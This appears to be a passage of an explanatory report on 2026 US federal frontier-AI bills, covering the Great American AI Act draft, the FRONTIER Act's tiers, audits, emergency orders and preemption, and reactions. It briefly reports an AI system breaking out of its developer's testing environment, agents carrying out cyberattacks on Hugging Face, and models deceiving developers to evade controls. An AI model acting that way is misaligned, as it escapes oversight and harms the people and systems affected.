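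The draft is stronger than the state laws on audits but weaker on small developers, and it allows more time for incident reports than New York and Illinois do. It is less clear how the penalties compare. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties may be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. But the draft counts violations by the day, so a long one could still be very expensive.

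The timetable would also leave a temporary gap. Section 121 has no delayed start, so states would immediately lose the power to enforce their rules on safety plans, while the federal plans and first audits might not be due for a year. CAISI would have up to 180 days to set up its incident reporting system. The duties on plans, incidents and audits would expire three years after enactment, together with the preemption and the section establishing CAISI. The whistleblower protections have no expiry date.

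### Responses to the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the groups they had consulted did not see it as a basis for productive dialogue. Lieu's opposition was a particular setback for Obernolte because they had led the task force together and the draft included two of Lieu's bills. Trahan replied on 9 June that she was open to changes but that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

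Americans for Responsible Innovation began running ads against preemption in Massachusetts before Trahan released the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said states already did far more on child safety and consumer protection.

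The sponsors answered the general case against preemption in an op-ed, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that AI's risks cross state lines, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". This is a good argument for a federal floor, which would protect people in states with no AI law, but a weaker one for making New York give up its 72-hour deadline. To justify that, the sponsors relied on their other argument, that developers need one clear standard.

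On 16 June, legislators from more than forty states asked Congress to reject the preemption, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signers included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Republicans such as Louis Blessing of Ohio and Doug Fiefia of Utah. They wrote that the draft would override state laws on developing AI without a federal framework to replace them. This is true of some laws, including California's rule on training data, but not of the frontier-model laws, which the draft does replace.

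The legislators also feared the draft would override laws on child abuse material, discrimination and privacy. Trahan's office had said before the letter that general laws on these subjects would survive. That assurance would not cover laws written specifically for AI, such as Texas's ban on developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks Section 121 would almost certainly preempt that ban.

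Attorneys general and governors had objected to preemption before the draft appeared. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) reported that Letitia James of New York led a letter from attorneys general in November 2025, with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, and said that every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called for state regulation even after Trump's executive order that December, according to Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025). The sponsors offered attorneys general a share in enforcing the federal rules. This would meet half of James's demand, since states could enforce the national standard but not write their own.

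Labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In March, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of lawmakers, had urged the House Democrats' AI commission to oppose preemption, calling it an attempt to silence local voices. Trahan's office said the draft would preserve general labour and workplace laws.

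A coalition of advocacy groups raised a different objection in a letter of 18 June, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The groups supported the draft's transparency rules and its funding for worker training, but argued that Congress could pass these separately and should not have to accept a ban on state regulation to get them. They were right in principle, but Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, and he might not have agreed to the federal duties without it.

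Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort overall but called the auditing system "aggressive" and worried that it could expose trade secrets. The draft would offer some protection against this by letting developers place reasonable security limits on auditors' access and exempting audit reports from public records requests.

### Bullock's case for narrower preemption

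Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. He sees value in the federal rules because the federal government can do things that states cannot. California's law lets a company comply with a safety plan that contains very little, and Bullock cites the brief, general plan published by Elon Musk's xAI. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could require better plans. The federal government would also build expertise that it might urgently need if AI became much more dangerous.

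Bullock makes a similar argument about audits. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. Under the federal draft, large developers would also hire their own auditors, but CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately safe. Much would depend on CAISI doing this well, because the draft would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

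Bullock weighs these benefits against the loss of existing state laws and, more importantly, of the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. More capable models may create new dangers in those years, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A framework that seemed adequate in 2026 could therefore remain in place long after it became too weak.

Trahan's office had already argued in June that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the issue. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their powers, but only after three years. Congress could also renew the preemption without renewing the safety duties, because the two expire under separate clauses.

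Bullock wanted the sponsors to fix the draft rather than abandon it. He expected most AI safety groups to support it or stay neutral if it preempted only state laws on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules covered. Trahan's office had signalled that it might strengthen the whistleblower protections and audit enforcement. In July, Obernolte introduced his next bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower preemption clause.

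## The FRONTIER Act and its revision without Obernolte

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after he and Trahan released their June draft. The new bill kept the draft's rules for frontier models and dropped its other subjects, such as AI education and layoffs. It would override far fewer state laws than the draft, but permanently. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as sponsors the six members who released the draft, three from each party.

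In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". One supporter pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### Three tiers of developer

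The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by the computing power they use, their revenue and their spending on AI development. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
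| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Published safety plan, yearly audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the top tier contains roughly five companies. It welcomes the lack of a revenue minimum in the lowest tier, because the June draft would have let a well-funded lab with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. The bill only partly fixes this, since such a lab would still need no safety plan or audit, however much it spent, until its revenue passed $50 million over three years.

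All frontier developers would have to publish a report on the intended uses, restrictions and any catastrophic risk assessments of each new or substantially modified model when they release it. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The June draft allowed 15 days. Like the state laws, the bill now counts a model deceiving its developer to evade controls as an incident. It also counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover rogue hacks like those that California's SB 53 missed.

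Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a safety plan and would then have to follow it. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days, which could stop companies from publishing nearly empty ones. Each year an auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it had followed its plan. Every three months the company would send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models.

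For very large developers, an IVO would also judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards were good enough. The test, as in June, is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate.

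The bill does not expressly require a company to follow an IVO's recommendations, although the under secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. The IVO has a reason to be candid, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe. The exception is if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make.

These assessments could take a long time to begin. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity gets its licence. Another weakness is that the under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

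Breaking the rules on reports, plans, audits or assessments could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, as in the June draft. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. State attorneys general could again opt in to receive reports and sue for these penalties, but they would normally have to notify the federal attorney general first.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". For example, if an IVO concluded that a company's newest model was giving users dangerous help with making a pathogen, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could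 skip this step if the danger were too urgent.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but also chooses who conducts the hearing. The secretary can then issue a final order lasting 90 days, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Each renewal lasts up to 90 more days and requires a new finding. The secretary must lift the order once the company meets its conditions or the danger has passed.

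The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. But no court can review a provisional order until a final order follows, except to hear a constitutional claim. If the secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, the company could lose 45 days of sales without ordinary court review. The secretary could not issue the same order again, because a second one would need materially different facts.

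Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. If an agency used another power for that purpose, the company could ask the court to block it. Officials could still restrict a model for other reasons. The limit would protect developers from improvised restrictions but make the government's response to an emergency depend heavily on one cabinet member.

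Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. State attorneys general would have no part in enforcing these orders.

### What Section 9 would block

Section 9, the preemption clause, bars states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

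- Transparency about catastrophic risks, including a developer's safety practices, test results and model capabilities.
- Outside audits and assessments of how a developer handles those risks, including any certification that a state requires before release.
- Reports to government bodies about safety or security incidents, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control.

States would keep four kinds of power. They could apply general laws that do not target AI developers. They could regulate how businesses and individuals use or deploy AI, as long as those rules put no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. They could also protect minors from harms caused by AI and set rules for their own purchase and use of AI systems.

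The clause is broader in some places than its sponsors describe. The parts on transparency and audits are limited to catastrophic risks, but the part on incidents covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit. It might therefore block a state law requiring developers of medical AI to report dangerous misdiagnoses, even though no single misdiagnosis would be catastrophic.

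In other respects the clause is narrow, and it does not mention limits on what developers may build. New York's proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require independent audits, which Section 9 would block, but the bill could also limit companies' computing power. That limit might survive because it does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, though a company could still argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole.

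The word "new" creates the most serious uncertainty. It could mean obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect, so the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive. It could also mean obligations beyond those in the federal law, regardless of when the state passed them. The ban on "enforcing" laws fits the second reading somewhat better, but a ban on enforcing only later state laws would also make sense. The June draft was clearer because it would have expressly barred states from keeping laws they already had.

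The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the sponsors intended the clause to target state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a court would start with the text and give limited weight to a summary from one sponsor's office. Courts often presume against preemption when a clause is ambiguous, so the three states would have a serious argument that their laws remain in force. Removing "new" from the clause, or naming the three laws in the bill, would have settled the matter.

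Unlike those in the June draft, the preemption and federal duties in the new bill have no expiry date, so states would regain their powers only if Congress passed another law. Bullock had worried that states could be stuck with an outdated federal framework. The new bill reduces the number of subjects on which that could happen, but removes the time limit.

### The two clauses applied to three state laws

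The June clause would have barred California for three years from enforcing SB 53's rules on safety plans, because deciding whether a model is safe enough to release counted as development. If Section 9 covers existing laws, it would permanently end California's power to require published plans, model reports and incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they protect disclosures by employees rather than requiring disclosures by developers. California might argue that it could still punish a company for breaking its published plan, because Section 9 mentions disclosing safety practices but not following them.

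The June draft would have preserved the main duties in Colorado's new law on automated decisions, since telling job applicants about an AI system and offering them a human review are rules about how AI is used. The law's requirement that developers give deployers technical documentation was more at risk, because complying might require a company to record details during training. Section 9 would leave the whole law in place, because the documentation concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk.

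*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, as saying that the June draft preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children". But the draft had no separate exception for children. Suppose a state requires companies that make chatbots for minors to offer parental controls and to train the chatbots not to encourage self-harm. Under the draft, the parental controls requirement would probably have survived as a rule about the product, but a company could have challenged the training requirement as a rule about development. Section 9 would protect both, because its exception for minors expressly mentions parental controls and content that promotes self-harm.

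The narrower clause would also preserve two other state laws that the June draft might have overridden. California could keep requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, at least where the requirement had no connection to catastrophic risk, and Texas could keep its ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

### Who supported the bill

The changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft because its preemption would have stopped states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. Its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, then called the FRONTIER Act the "best proposal (so far)" for binding rules on frontier models, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan credited the group's criticism with improving the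 bill.

Section 9 would still prevent states from passing some of the rules that Public Knowledge had wanted to protect, since transparency and evaluation are two of its three subjects. But federal rules would now cover roughly the same subjects, and states would keep their powers over privacy and consumer protection.

*Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects praise from other groups. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but noted that it still had flaws. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked that it focused on a handful of companies and left everyone else alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, considered it meaningfully better than the draft but said that important issues remained.

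The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. But it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, and it asked for clearer rules on audits. Its concern about timing was justified because the bill leaves the same temporary gap as the June draft between the start of preemption and the first federal safety plans. Delaying preemption would be an easy fix and would put little extra burden on developers because they already have to prepare for the state laws.

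Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September, the group joined others in asking the Senate for a federal floor, which Section 9 does not provide.

Trahan's collection includes no state officials. The bill answers some of the objections that state legislators raised in June, especially those about laws on child abuse material, discrimination and privacy, but it does not meet Letitia James's demand that every state be able to write and enforce its own AI rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, defended uniform standards as better than a fifty-state patchwork. However, the three existing frontier laws are already much alike.

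House Democrats also moved closer to the sponsors on the need to act. On 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter asking House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. Obernolte signed it, as did Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who had rejected the June draft within hours. The letter followed cyberattacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and described recent incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), published by Trahan's office. In the passages published there, the signers ask for stronger oversight, security and transparency but do not mention preemption, so Lieu and Foushee could support those requests without accepting Section 9.

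According to LegiScan, the House took no action on the bill after referring it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it.

### Trahan's revision and the midterms

By 4 December 2026 Trahan had released a revised FRONTIER Act that, unlike the July bill, would not override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois could therefore keep any frontier rules that are stricter than the federal ones, and New York could add the independent audits proposed in the successor to its RAISE Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and would let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

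Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill, which leaves it without a Republican sponsor, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues give no reason for his absence. Preemption is a likely obstacle, since a federal floor would leave developers facing different state rules and Obernolte has wanted a single standard since at least 2025.

Two other proposals released that week also leave stronger state laws in place: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Beyer, fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, by Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California. Hashim and colleagues call the lack of preemption in all three proposals "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

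That shift became more important when Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections. When they take over in January 2027, Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, probably to Cantwell, its senior Democrat. Democratic leaders will also decide which AI bills reach the House floor, so they will have less reason to accept preemption just to get a vote. They will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump's signature unless they can override a veto.

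The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Obernolte's July bill, Trahan's revision and Cruz's SANDBOX Act would all have to be reintroduced in the new Congress under new numbers. Sponsors can reuse their texts but will need to find cosponsors and win committee approval again. Even if no bill passes, some developers may have to hire outside auditors, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to do so.
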